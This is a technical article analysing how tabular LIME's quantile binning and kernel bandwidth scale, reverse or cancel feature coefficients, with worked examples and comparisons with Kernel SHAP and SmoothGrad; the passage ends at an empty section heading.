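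In the LIME chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar calls it problematic that LIME samples around the centre of the training data rather than around the instance. But he adds that sampling this way makes it more likely that some samples get a different prediction from the instance, which gives LIME something to learn from. If a classifier returns the same answer everywhere near the instance, a strictly local explanation would give every feature a coefficient of zero.

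Default tabular LIME can't be more local than a cell, even with a tiny bandwidth. $B_j$ always gives the three other bins equal weight, however far they are from the instance. For a field in the wettest rainfall quartile, the driest quartile gets the same weight as the second-wettest.

### Models without interactions

A model is *additive* if it is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$. The curves $f_k$ can have any shape, but the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. For such a model, every term except $f_j$ has the same mean in $A_j$ and $B_j$, because the other features have the same distribution in both. These terms cancel, leaving

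$$\beta_j^f=\big(\text{mean of } f_j \text{ in the instance's bin}\big)-\big(\text{mean of } f_j \text{ over the other } p-1 \text{ bins}\big).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ cancels out. After some algebra, it also cancels from Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for additive models, although they mention this only for linear models.

Suppose the yield model is additive and its temperature term averages 2, 4, 6 and 4 tonnes in the four bins, from coldest to hottest. For a field in the third bin, the coefficient is $6-(2+4+4)/3\approx2.67$. In the coldest bin it is $2-(4+6+4)/3\approx-2.67$. In the second and fourth bins it is zero at every bandwidth, because the bin's average of 4 equals the average of the other three bins. LIME would therefore give temperature no weight for half of the fields, even though the model uses it.

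So the bandwidth affects LIME's coefficients only through interactions between features in the output being explained. Logistic regression, for instance, is additive on the log-odds scale, but LIME normally explains its probability, which is not additive because the final step maps the sum nonlinearly to a value between 0 and 1. If the sum is already very large or very negative, another feature can barely change the probability. The bandwidth can therefore change LIME's coefficients for a logistic regression's probability, though it would not change them if LIME explained the log-odds.

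Molnar warns that the choice of kernel width can reverse an explanation. This warning applies to binned LIME when two features interact, but his example has only one feature. He fits surrogates of three different widths at $x=1.6$ and asks whether the true local effect is negative, positive or absent. The lines in his figure are evidently fitted to the feature's raw value. Binned LIME can't behave this way in the limit, because a model with one feature is additive. With default settings, the coefficient for one feature converges to the model's mean output in the instance's bin minus its mean output in the other bins, whatever the width.

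### A coefficient that changes sign

Suppose the yield model has two features, fertiliser and rainfall, and the instance is a field in the top quartile of both. Heavy fertiliser adds 1 tonne when rainfall is in the top quartile and costs half a tonne otherwise, perhaps because it burns dry crops. Without heavy fertiliser, the yield stays at a baseline that we can set to zero. In terms of the interpretable features, with $z_1$ for fertiliser and $z_2$ for rainfall,

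$$f=z_1\,(1.5\,z_2-0.5).$$

The effect of fertiliser is $+1$ when rainfall is in the instance's bin, which has probability $q$, and $-0.5$ when it isn't. The effect of rainfall is $1.5$ with heavy fertiliser and zero without it. The coefficients are therefore

$$\beta_1^f=q\cdot1+(1-q)\cdot(-0.5)=1.5q-0.5,\qquad \beta_2^f=1.5q .$$

The fertiliser coefficient is negative when $q$ is below $1/3$ and positive when it is above. With four bins, $q=1/3$ when $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}=2/3$, so $\nu=1/\sqrt{2\ln1.5}\approx1.11$.

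| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Keep probability $q$ | Fertiliser | Rainfall | Surrogate's value at the instance (the model's is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| 1.06 | 0.342 | 0.013 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1.11 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.22 | 0.318 | −0.024 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| no weighting | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.16 |

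It rained heavily on this field, so the fertiliser helped, and LIME gives it a positive weight when the bandwidth $\nu$ is small. When $\nu$ is large, the weight is negative, because three quarters of the simulated fields are drier and heavy fertiliser does harm on average. Both signs are correct. A farmer who wants to know why the prediction for this field was high needs the weight for small $\nu$, while the weight for large $\nu$ is better for general advice on fertiliser without a rain forecast. The bar chart doesn't show which of these two questions the user has asked.

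The software's default for two features is $\nu=0.75\sqrt2\approx1.06$, just below the bandwidth at which the sign flips, so the limit of the coefficient is positive but only 0.013. The formula that Garreau and von Luxburg print for the default gives 1.22 and a negative coefficient. *Explaining the Explainer* gives the default as $0.75d$, which would be 1.5 here, with a coefficient of −0.06. A mistake about the default can therefore reverse the sign in this example. Sampling noise can also reverse it, since the standard error with 5,000 samples is about as large as the coefficient of 0.013.

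Such reversals also happen on real data. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor on the Wine data, a public table of chemical measurements of wines. They ran LIME 100 times with 1,000 samples per run, and the coefficient of the third feature changed sign as the bandwidth varied. Each bump in a kernel model is a product of one factor per feature, so the features interact and the theory does not rule out a reversal. However, this example covers one coefficient for one instance, so it is little evidence of how often reversals happen.

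In the formula with $\Delta_j(S)$, the coefficient of feature $j$ is a weighted average of the $\Delta_j(S)$, so if the feature raises the average output in every context, its coefficient is positive at every bandwidth. The sign can change with the bandwidth only if the feature raises the average output in some contexts and lowers it in others.

Molnar knows of no good way to choose the kernel width. He considers the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME on tabular data, and he advises trying several widths to see whether the explanations make sense. The keep probability makes this easier. LIME's draws don't depend on $\nu$, so a user can query the model once and refit the same samples with different weights. If a coefficient changes by more than the noise, the model must have interactions that involve this feature, and a user can look for them by splitting the samples by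 another feature's bin. In the fertiliser example, splitting by rainfall would show the two effects, $+1$ and $-0.5$. A coefficient that doesn't change is weaker evidence that there are no such interactions, because different interactions can offset one another.

### Features the model ignores

If the model never uses feature $j$, then $A_j=B_j$, because moving the feature to another bin changes neither the output nor the distribution of the other features. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficient is then exactly zero in the limit, for every bandwidth and instance. With a finite number of samples, an unused feature still gets a small coefficient that varies around zero from run to run.

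This would not be guaranteed if LIME preserved the correlations in the training data. Suppose a credit model uses income but not postcode area, and the two are strongly correlated. LIME samples them independently, so the postcode doesn't help the surrogate predict the model's output, and its coefficient is zero. If the samples kept the correlation, the postcode could get a nonzero coefficient, because it would help predict where an applicant's income lies within its bin. LIME's zero correctly indicates that the model doesn't use the postcode, but it doesn't show that the model treats postcodes equally, since income can carry much of the same information.

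However, a coefficient of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Temperature had a coefficient of zero in two of its four bins, and fertiliser had one at a bandwidth of 1.11. The zeros for temperature result from the choice of bins, so changing the bandwidth would not remove them, but fertiliser would have a nonzero coefficient at any other bandwidth.

### One explanation for each cell

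Moving the instance $\xi$ within its cell, so that each feature stays in the same bin, doesn't change the samples, their interpretable features or their weights. All instances in the same cell therefore have the same limit explanation, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. With ten features and four bins per feature, there are at most about a million different limit explanations for any given model and bandwidth.

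The software comes very close to this, although it includes the instance itself as the first row. For ten features and default settings, that row shifts a coefficient by about 0.0015 times the gap between the model's and the surrogate's outputs at the instance. Two people in the same cell will see somewhat different bar charts, almost entirely because of sampling noise.

Cells can be very large. The top income bin runs from the 75th percentile to the highest income in the training set, so a well-paid teacher and a millionaire may get the same explanation if they match in the other columns. But two applicants whose incomes differ by one pound can get different explanations if a quartile falls between them, even when the model's predictions for them are almost identical.

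It follows that the surrogate can't match the model throughout a cell, unless the model is constant there. Its value at the instance is the sum of all the coefficients and the intercept, which equals

$$\beta_0^f+\sum_{j=1}^d\beta_j^f=\mathbb E_\pi[f(x)]+\sum_{j=1}^d\big(A_j-\mathbb E_\pi[f(x)]\big).$$

The surrogate's value at the instance is the overall weighted average plus, for each feature, the shift in that average when the feature is held in the instance's bin. This value is the same for every instance in the cell. If the predicted probability of default falls from 0.9 to 0.1 within a cell, the surrogate still gives all the applicants in it the same value. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that tabular LIME lacks *local accuracy*, the property that an explanation reproduces the model's output at the instance.

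A smaller bandwidth solves only part of the problem. As $\nu$ goes to zero, all the averages on the right-hand side approach the average over the instance's cell, and so does the surrogate's value. In the fertiliser example, the model is constant in each cell, so this is enough, and the surrogate's value rises from 0.16 without weighting to 1. In the default-risk example, the surrogate would match the average risk in the cell but would still be wrong for most applicants.

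### Correlated columns

LIME's independent draws affect both $A_j$ and $B_j$. Molnar lists these draws among LIME's limitations because the surrogate can learn from unlikely data points.

If two columns always fall in the same quartile, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches, the real data occupy only four of the sixteen possible pairs of quartiles. LIME spreads its samples evenly over all sixteen, so three quarters of them are impossible combinations, such as a tall height in centimetres with a short one in inches. The coefficients therefore depend on the model's predictions for people who could not exist.

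A small bandwidth makes this problem worse for $B_j$, even though it keeps the comparison close to the instance. In the limit of small $\nu$, the height in inches stays in the instance's bin while the height in centimetres moves to one of the other three bins, so all of $B_j$ comes from empty cells and only $A_j$ relies on people who could exist. With no weighting, a quarter of each average comes from occupied cells.

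When correlations are less extreme, the cells that differ from the instance's cell in only one feature may contain some training rows, which a user can count. If they contain hardly any, the most local version of the coefficient compares the model's output in the instance's cell, where there was training data, with its output in cells where there was almost none.

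## How binning scales, reverses or cancels the weight of a linear feature

With a linear model, anyone can check LIME's answer against the model itself. Take

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_jx_j ,$$

where the slope $a_j$ is the rise in output per unit of feature $j$. Let $m_{j,b}$ be the mean of the values that LIME samples for feature $j$ in bin $b$, and let $b^\star$ be the bin that contains $\xi_j$. Corollary 4 in Garreau and von Luxburg's paper gives the limit of the coefficient as

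$$\beta_j^f=a_jv_j,\qquad v_j=m_{j,b^\star}-\frac1{p-1}\sum_{b\ne b^\star}m_{j,b}.$$

The factor $v_j$ is the mean of the sampled values in the instance's bin, minus the average of the means of the other bins. The formula is a special case of the result for additive models and, like that result, does not depend on the bandwidth $\nu$. The 100 runs on linear models with 10 and 20 features tested this formula and agreed with the theory.

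For a linear function, LIME's coefficient for each feature is the function's slope in that feature multiplied by a factor $v_j$. This factor depends on the training data, the bins and the position of the instance, and it can be small, negative or zero. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the explanations as proportional to the function's coefficients, which is true for each feature separately, but each feature has its own factor.

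The factor $v_j$ has the units of the feature, so changing a column from kilometres to metres multiplies $v_j$ by 1,000 and divides the slope by 1,000. The coefficient stays the same, so a user can compare the bars of features measured in different units.

### One slope, four coefficients

Suppose the training values of a feature are uniform between −10 and 10 and its slope is 1. The quartiles cut the range at −5, 0 and 5, and the means of the four bins are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. For an instance in the lowest bin,

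$$v_j=-7.5-\frac{-2.5+2.5+7.5}{3}=-10 .$$

The same calculation gives −3.3, 3.3 and 10 for the other three bins. LIME's coefficient therefore takes four different values, two of them negative, even though the model's slope is 1 everywhere.

A feature can therefore have a negative coefficient even when the model's output rises with it. Suppose a linear model predicts higher yields for soil with more potassium. For a field whose potassium is in the second-lowest quartile, LIME gives potassium a negative coefficient. A grower who took this to mean that potassium harms the crop would withhold it, even though the model predicts that more would raise the yield.

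The bar measures the difference in average output between having the value in its present range and having it elsewhere. *bLIMEy* (2019), which breaks LIME-like explainers down into interchangeable modules, describes LIME's goal as quantifying the positive or negative effect of changing the ranges in which the instance lies. This is why the software labels each bar with the range. In the uniform example, a bar labelled "−5 to 0" with a weight of −3.3 means that the output is 3.3 lower on average when the feature is in this range than when it is in one of the other three.

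The comparison depends on the user's training set. A salary of £40,000 could be in the top quartile of one town and the bottom quartile of another. If the model gives income a positive slope, LIME gives this salary a positive weight when run with the first town's data and a negative weight when run with the second's, even though the model, the applicant and the prediction are the same. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that anyone can manipulate the explanation by altering the distribution of the sampled data, and they count this among the faults of combining bins with a linear surrogate.

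### When the coefficient vanishes

The factor $v_j$ is zero whenever the mean of the instance's bin equals the average of the other means. Cut the uniform feature into five bins instead of four, and the means become −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. For an instance in the middle bin,

$$v_j=0-\frac{-8-4+4+8}{4}=0,$$

and the coefficient is zero whatever the slope, be it 1 or 1,000.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features, which they explained first with four bins per feature and then with five. Weight that was plainly there with four bins vanished with five. Neither the model nor its prediction had changed. (When LIME measures distance on the raw inputs, an unlucky bandwidth can also cancel a coefficient, as *Explaining the Explainer* shows.)

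This would be common, because with five quantile bins, a fifth of the training rows fall in the middle bin of any given feature. If ten features all have symmetric distributions, on average two of them drop out of a row's explanation.

Sampling noise makes a cancelled coefficient hard to recognise. Suppose there are ten features like the uniform one, all with slope 1. With 5,000 samples, regression theory gives a standard error of roughly 0.5. A coefficient of 3.3 is much larger than this, but a cancelled coefficient comes out somewhere around ±0.5, so the user can't tell it from the coefficient of a feature that the model never uses.

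Sokol and Flach trace the loss to the zero-one coding of the bins. In one of their drawings, the instance's bin has a bin of one class to its left and two bins of the other class to its right. The coding merges these three bins, so the surrogate cannot separate left from right. For a linear feature, the outputs are lower below the instance's bin and higher above it, and when that bin is the middle one, the two differences cancel.

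### Jumps at the bin boundaries

The limit of the coefficient jumps whenever $\xi_j$ crosses into another bin. In the uniform example with four bins, each jump is 6.7. The limit is 3.3 at $\xi_j = 4.99$ and 10 at $\xi_j = 5.01$, although the prediction changes by only 0.02. The sign flips at zero, from −3.3 at $\xi_j = -0.01$ to 3.3 at $\xi_j = 0.01$.

People who compare attribution methods sometimes ask for *demand monotonicity*, which means that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature should raise its attribution. Tabular LIME fails this if "raise" means a strict increase, since the attribution stays the same when the feature moves within a bin. In the limit, it satisfies a weaker form: the coefficient never falls as $\xi_j$ rises, because each bin's average output is at least as high as that of the bin below.

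As the uniform feature rises from −10 to 10, the absolute value of its coefficient falls from 10 to 3.3 and then rises back to 10. LIME orders its bars by absolute value, so this feature can move down the chart and back up even though its weight in the model stays the same.

### Comparison with Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP also compares the instance with a baseline. For a linear model its value for feature $j$ is

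$$\phi_j=a_j\big(\xi_j-\mathbb E[x_j]\big).$$

Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) states this as a corollary for independent features, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) contains a proof. If we fix some features at the instance's values and average the model over the rest, then also fixing feature $j$ changes the average output by $a_j(\xi_j-\mathbb E[x_j])$, whichever features we had already fixed. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is a weighted average of these changes, so it equals the same amount.

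By default, Kernel SHAP averages over a fixed reference set without regard to how the features depend on each other, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explainers of this type. For a linear model, the formula is therefore the same even when the columns are correlated, with $\mathbb E[x_j]$ as the mean of $x_j$ over the reference set.

LIME's coefficient can be put in nearly the same form. Let $\bar m_j$ be the average of all $p$ bin means. Then

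$$\beta_j^f=\frac{p}{p-1}\,a_j\big(m_{j,b^\star}-\bar m_j\big).$$

Unlike Kernel SHAP, LIME replaces $\xi_j$ with the mean of its bin. It also multiplies the resulting weight by $p/(p-1)$, which is 4/3 for quartiles, because its baseline excludes the instance's own bin, while Kernel SHAP's includes it. For the uniform feature, a value of 7.5 gets a weight of 7.5 from Kernel SHAP and 10 from LIME.

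Kernel SHAP also gives a feature with a positive slope a negative attribution when its value is below average, and a zero attribution when its value is exactly average. Binning in LIME makes the weight zero over a whole interval instead of at a single point, and makes the sign change in a jump.

Kernel SHAP and LIME also differ in what their values add up to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that Kernel SHAP treats the unaltered instance as a hard constraint, so its values and the base value must add up to the prediction. (Lundberg and Lee's corollary gives the base value as the model's constant term, but it must be the average prediction for the sum to be correct.) LIME's intercept and coefficients add up to $a_0+\sum_ja_jm_{j,b^\star}$, the model's output at the mean of the samples in the instance's cell. For a model with only the uniform feature and an instance at 9, this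 total is 7.5.

### Skewed columns

An even number of bins avoids cancellation when a distribution is symmetric, but many real columns are skewed. Suppose a column, such as the waiting times between random events, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the model again has slope 1 in that column. Each quartile bin holds a quarter of the rows, but the bins have very unequal widths.

| Quartile bin | Range | Mean of LIME's samples | LIME's coefficient | Kernel SHAP's value |
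|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 to 0.29 | 0.14 | −1.25 | −1 to −0.71 |
| Second | 0.29 to 0.69 | 0.48 | −0.79 | −0.71 to −0.31 |
| Third | 0.69 to 1.39 | 1.01 | −0.09 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Highest | above 1.39 | 2.67 | 2.13 | above 0.39 |

With four bins, but not with five, the coefficient in the third bin is nearly zero. It would be exactly zero if LIME drew its values from the training rows, because the mean of an exponential distribution's third quartile bin equals the mean of the whole distribution. For values between 1 and 1.39, which make up about 12% of the rows, LIME and Kernel SHAP give opposite signs. In the highest bin, LIME gives 2.13 for both a value of 1.4 and a value of 7, while Kernel SHAP gives 0.4 and 6.

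The means in the table are those of the truncated Gaussian that LIME samples from, and they can differ from the means of the training values. In the highest bin the training values average only 2.39. (*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a scheme for documenting explainers with LIME as a worked case, describes the sampling within a bin as uniform, which would move the mean further still, to the middle of the range.)

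An outlier makes the gap much larger. Suppose this column has 1,000 rows and a typing error changes one value to 1,000. The training values in the highest bin then have a mean of about 6.4 and a standard deviation of about 63. LIME samples from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's lower edge, so most samples are large and their mean is about 53. The coefficient in the third bin changes from −0.09 to about −17. Kernel SHAP's values shift by only about 1 if its reference set is the same 1,000 rows.

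Tied values cause another distortion. The theory has LIME draw each bin with probability $1/p$, but the code draws bins as often as they occur in the training data, as one can see in *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's tabular module on Hugging Face. For quartiles without ties, the two are the same. Otherwise, if $w$ is the share of training rows in the instance's bin and $\bar m_j$ is now the average of the bin means weighted by these shares, the coefficient becomes

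$$\beta_j^f=\frac{a_j\,(m_{j,b^\star}-\bar m_j)}{1-w}.$$

Suppose 90% of the people in a table have no investment income. All three quartiles are zero, so LIME makes only two bins, zero and above zero. If its samples in the upper bin average £1,000 and the model's slope for this feature is 1, a person with no investment income gets a coefficient of −1,000. Kernel SHAP, with a baseline of £100, gives −100. LIME compares this person only with the 10% who have investment income, so the most common value in the column gets a very large weight.

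When Sokol and Flach solved the regression by hand, they similarly found that the coefficients depend, unexpectedly, on the number of points sampled in each box. They also found that the boundaries between the bins that don't contain the explained point are irrelevant. This holds as long as the samples stay the same, since the surrogate codes all those bins as zero. In LIME, the boundaries also affect the sampling, so moving one can still change the coefficients.

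### Other bins, or none

Besides quartiles and deciles, LIME's API reference lists an entropy-based binning method, and users can also write their own method or turn binning off. The R version accepts any number of bins and lets users turn off quantile bins, according to R Documentation's *Create a model explanation function based on training data*. The table below shows the limits for the uniform feature with slope 1 at five positions of the instance.

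| Value $\xi_j$ | 2 bins | 4 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins | Kernel SHAP | LIME without bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −3.3 | 0 | −1.1 | −1 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 5 | 3.3 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5.8 |

With more bins, LIME's coefficients get closer to Kernel SHAP values rather than to the feature's slope. The rounding gets finer and the stretch $p/(p-1)$ approaches 1. With deciles, the jumps shrink from 6.7 to 2.2. The sign of each coefficient still depends on which side of the baseline the value lies. Deciles also make each coefficient noisier, because fewer samples share the instance's bin. With ten features and the default bandwidth, the standard error rises by about 40% for residuals of the same size.

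With two bins, the weight of a linear feature never cancels, because the feature's coefficient is plus or minus the difference between the upper and lower bin means. But LIME then treats a value just above the cut the same as the maximum.

For each feature, the entropy method fits a small decision tree to the class labels and uses the tree's thresholds as bin boundaries. This gives at most eight bins, often of very unequal size, so the factor $1/(1-w)$ varies from bin to bin. The boundaries fall where the classes change, which suits a classifier with sharp thresholds, but a linear output has none. The method can also produce a bin whose mean is close or equal to the average of the others.

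Sokol and Flach prefer bins that follow the black-box model's predictions to bins that follow only the distribution of the data. A user can partly achieve this by giving the entropy method the model's predicted classes as labels, but the bins would still be the same for every instance. Sokol and Flach object to that too, comparing it to applying one picture's superpixels to unrelated pictures. They propose replacing the linear surrogate with a decision tree, which learns its bins as it is fitted and can separate low values from high ones. *LIMEtree* (2020) develops this idea and points out that any fixed rule for the boundaries, including quartiles, is arbitrary. But a tree gives the user rules instead of one weight per feature, so it replaces LIME's bar chart rather than correcting it.

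Of the settings in the table, only turning binning off recovers the direction of the slope. By default, LIME then draws each feature from a Gaussian with the training mean and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and fits the surrogate to the standardised values. A linear model is also linear in these values, so without a penalty the fit is exact. The coefficient is $a_j\sigma_j$, the change in output when the feature rises by one standard deviation, with no jumps or cancellation. Sampling around the instance, an option that works only without bins, gives the same coefficient.

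*LIMEtree* calls the procedure without bins fragile and notes that its explanations describe the importance of raw features instead of sensitivity to interpretable ranges. For a linear model, the coefficients then no longer depend on the instance. Potassium would get the same positive bar for a field that has almost none as for one that has plenty, and the first grower could not see from the bar that a lack of potassium is why the predicted yield is low.

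## Distances on raw inputs, and the link to gradients

Default LIME measures distance in bins, so the bandwidth has no effect on a linear model's coefficients. *Explaining the Explainer*, the first mathematical analysis of LIME, measures distance on the raw inputs, which allows the bandwidth to shrink a coefficient to zero or reverse its sign. Without bins, the coefficients become averages of the model's *gradient*, the vector of its slopes at a point.

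### A Gaussian weight on Gaussian samples

The analysis keeps the quartile bins and the zero-one features but changes two other steps. It draws feature $j$ of every sample from a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, instead of using a separate truncated Gaussian for each bin. It also weights a sample $x$ by its ordinary distance from the instance,

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\|x-\xi\|^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

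To see the effect of the weights, multiply the density of one feature by its factor in the weight. Both are exponentials of a quadratic, so completing the square gives

$$\frac{(x_j-\xi_j)^2}{\nu^2}+\frac{(x_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma^2}=\frac{(x_j-\tilde\mu_j)^2}{\tilde\sigma^2}+\text{constant},$$

$$\tilde\mu_j=\frac{\nu^2\mu_j+\sigma^2\xi_j}{\nu^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\frac{\nu^2\sigma^2}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

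The weighted samples therefore behave like equally weighted draws from a Gaussian with mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$. (The paper's main text writes this variance as $\tilde\sigma$, without the square.) $\tilde\mu$ lies between the instance and the data mean. It approaches the instance as $\nu$ shrinks and the data mean as $\nu$ grows, and is halfway between them when $\nu=\sigma$. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that for any sampler, one can drop the weights and draw from a distribution proportional to the weight times the original density without changing the unpenalised limit.

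### The theorem for linear models

Take $f(x)=a^\top x+b$, and let $q_-$ and $q_+$ be the edges of the bin that contains $\xi_j$. Let $\alpha_j$ be the probability that a draw from the new Gaussian falls in this bin, and define

$$\theta_j=\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(e^{-(q_+-\tilde\mu_j)^2/2\tilde\sigma^2}-e^{-(q_--\tilde\mu_j)^2/2\tilde\sigma^2}\right).$$

Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the limit of the coefficient as

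$$\beta_j=\frac{-a_j\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)} .$$

This has a simple meaning. The mean of the new Gaussian inside the bin is $\tilde\mu_j-\theta_j/\alpha_j$, and its mean outside the bin is $\tilde\mu_j+\theta_j/(1-\alpha_j)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\beta_j=a_j\,\big(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ inside the bin}-\text{mean of } x_j \text{ outside it}\big).$$

As with the default distance, the coefficient is the slope times a difference between two means, but the means now depend on the bandwidth and on the exact value of $\xi_j$.

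One test in *Explaining the Explainer* applied LIME to $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ with ten features, 10,000 samples and $\nu=1$. Over 20 runs, the coefficients clustered around the predicted values, about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the eight unused features. The signs match those of the slopes, but the first coefficient is nearly three times as large as the second in magnitude, even though the slopes are equally steep. The paper therefore advises against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

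The paper's abstract describes the coefficients as proportional to the gradient, but this again holds only for each feature separately, and the theorem covers only linear models. For a kernel model of Boston house prices, inserting estimated slopes at the instance into the formula gave values that roughly matched LIME's output at $\nu=1$. The two may not match at larger bandwidths, because the fit then also depends on the model's slopes far from the instance.

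### A bandwidth that switches a feature off

The coefficient is zero when $\theta_j=0$. This happens when the new Gaussian has the same density at both edges of the bin, so $\tilde\mu_j$ must be the bin's midpoint $m=(q_-+q_+)/2$. Solving for the bandwidth gives

$$\nu_{\text{crit}}^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{\xi_j-m}{m-\mu_j}.$$

The right-hand side is positive only if the midpoint lies between the data mean and the instance. With quartile bins, this means the instance must be in the outer half of one of the two middle bins, where about 24% of values drawn from the Gaussian fall. The two outermost bins extend to infinity, so no bandwidth can cancel the coefficient of a feature whose value falls in one of them.

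Suppose a feature has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and slope 1, and the instance's value is 0.5. This value falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674, which has midpoint 0.337, so the critical bandwidth is $\sqrt{0.163/0.337}\approx0.695$.

| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Centre $\tilde\mu_j$ | Mean inside the bin | Mean outside the bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.74 | −0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.19 |
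| 0.695 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| no weighting | 0 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.43 |

A small bandwidth gives a negative coefficient for a function that rises everywhere. At $\nu=0.2$, the samples with significant weight are close to 0.5, and those outside the bin are mostly just above 0.674, its nearer edge, so the output is higher outside the bin than inside it. Someone who lowered the bandwidth to get a more local explanation would get a coefficient with the opposite sign to the slope.

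*Explaining the Explainer* demonstrates the effect by rerunning the ten-feature test with $\nu=0.53$ instead of 1. The second feature disappears from the explanation, although the model depends on it as strongly as on the first. The first keeps a clearly nonzero coefficient, so the bandwidth is not so small that every coefficient shrinks to zero.

### Why the default distance prevents this

Under the default distance, all samples in the same bin of feature $j$ get the same factor for that feature. A smaller bandwidth reduces the weights of the three other bins by the same proportion, so the means inside and outside the bin stay the same. In the example above, the coefficient would be 0.43 at every bandwidth.

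The raw and default distances behave differently for linear models, although *Explaining the Explainer* treats the raw distance as a smoothed version of the default that behaves the same way. In their later paper, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the difference arises because the earlier paper used one Gaussian for all bins.

The formulas suggest that the weights are responsible instead. The constant value of 0.43 comes from that same single Gaussian with the default weights. Conversely, suppose LIME samples each bin separately, as the software does, but uses the raw distance. For an instance in the upper half of the third quartile bin of a symmetric feature with positive slope, the coefficient is positive at a large bandwidth. At a very small bandwidth it is negative, because the only samples outside the bin with appreciable weight are just above its upper edge, so it must pass through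 zero at some bandwidth in between.

### The surrogate's error at the instance

A corollary in *Explaining the Explainer* gives the surrogate's value at the instance as $f(\tilde\mu)-\sum_ja_j\theta_j/\alpha_j$. As with the default distance, this is the model's output at the weighted mean of the samples in the instance's cell, so the error is

$$\hat f(\xi)-f(\xi)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_j\,\big(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ inside the bin}-\xi_j\big).$$

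Errors from different features can cancel, but they usually don't. In 100 repetitions of the ten-feature test, the errors clustered around the predicted value, away from zero.

The paper suggests that this error may hint at how reliable the explanation is. The example with one feature gives a reason for caution, because as $\nu$ falls from 1 to 0.2, the surrogate's error at the instance shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07, but its coefficient goes from 0.13 to −0.31, which has the opposite sign from the slope.

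### Without bins, regression returns an average gradient

Now let the surrogate use the raw features, with samples from a Gaussian centred on the instance with variance $s^2$ and no further weights. With one feature, the least-squares slope is the covariance of $x$ and $f(x)$ divided by the variance of $x$, which equals $\mathbb E[(x-\xi)f(x)]/s^2$. The Gaussian density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(x)=-(x-\xi)\varphi(x)/s^2$, so integration by parts gives

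$$\frac{\mathbb E[(x-\xi)f(x)]}{s^2}=-\int f(x)\,\varphi'(x)\,dx=\int f'(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx=\mathbb E[f'(x)] .$$

This identity is *Stein's lemma*. With several features, the same holds for each partial derivative, so the vector of coefficients is the average gradient of $f$ around the instance, which the regression obtains using only the model's outputs.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, call this version of LIME *C-LIME*, for continuous LIME. They prove that in the limit it agrees with SmoothGrad, a method that computes the gradient at many noisy copies of the input and averages the results. For Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, both methods return

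$$\Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(x,f(x)\big).$$

The theorem is stated for every function, but it fails for functions with jumps, such as decision trees. One example is the function that equals 1 for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise, explained at zero. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME detects the step, but its coefficient is about $0.4/s$, which grows without limit as the noise level $s$ shrinks. Networks with continuous activation functions have no jumps, so the theorem applies to them.

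Agarwal and colleagues tested the agreement on two-layer neural networks for three classification tasks: an artificial one with two features, one on Polish company bankruptcies with 15, and one on online shopping sessions with 11. At a noise variance of 1, the average distance between the two explanations became small after as few as 100 perturbed samples, far fewer than their theoretical bounds require. SmoothGrad settled faster, as one would expect from the case of a linear model, where a single gradient gives all the slopes exactly while a regression with an intercept needs at least $d+1$ model outputs.

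Unlike the binned version's explanation, C-LIME's doesn't jump when the instance crosses a bin boundary. Agarwal and colleagues state that if no gradient of $f$ is longer than $G$, then moving the instance by a distance $r$ changes the limit explanation by at most $Gr/(2s)$. This constant is too small. For $f(x)=|x|$, where $G=1$, the explanation changes near zero at a rate of about $0.8/s$, but the bound allows only $0.5/s$. Doubling the constant repairs the bound, so nearby instances still get similar explanations. The bound weakens as the noise gets smaller, because a nearly exact gradient can change abruptly from one point to the next.

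### The gradient around which point?

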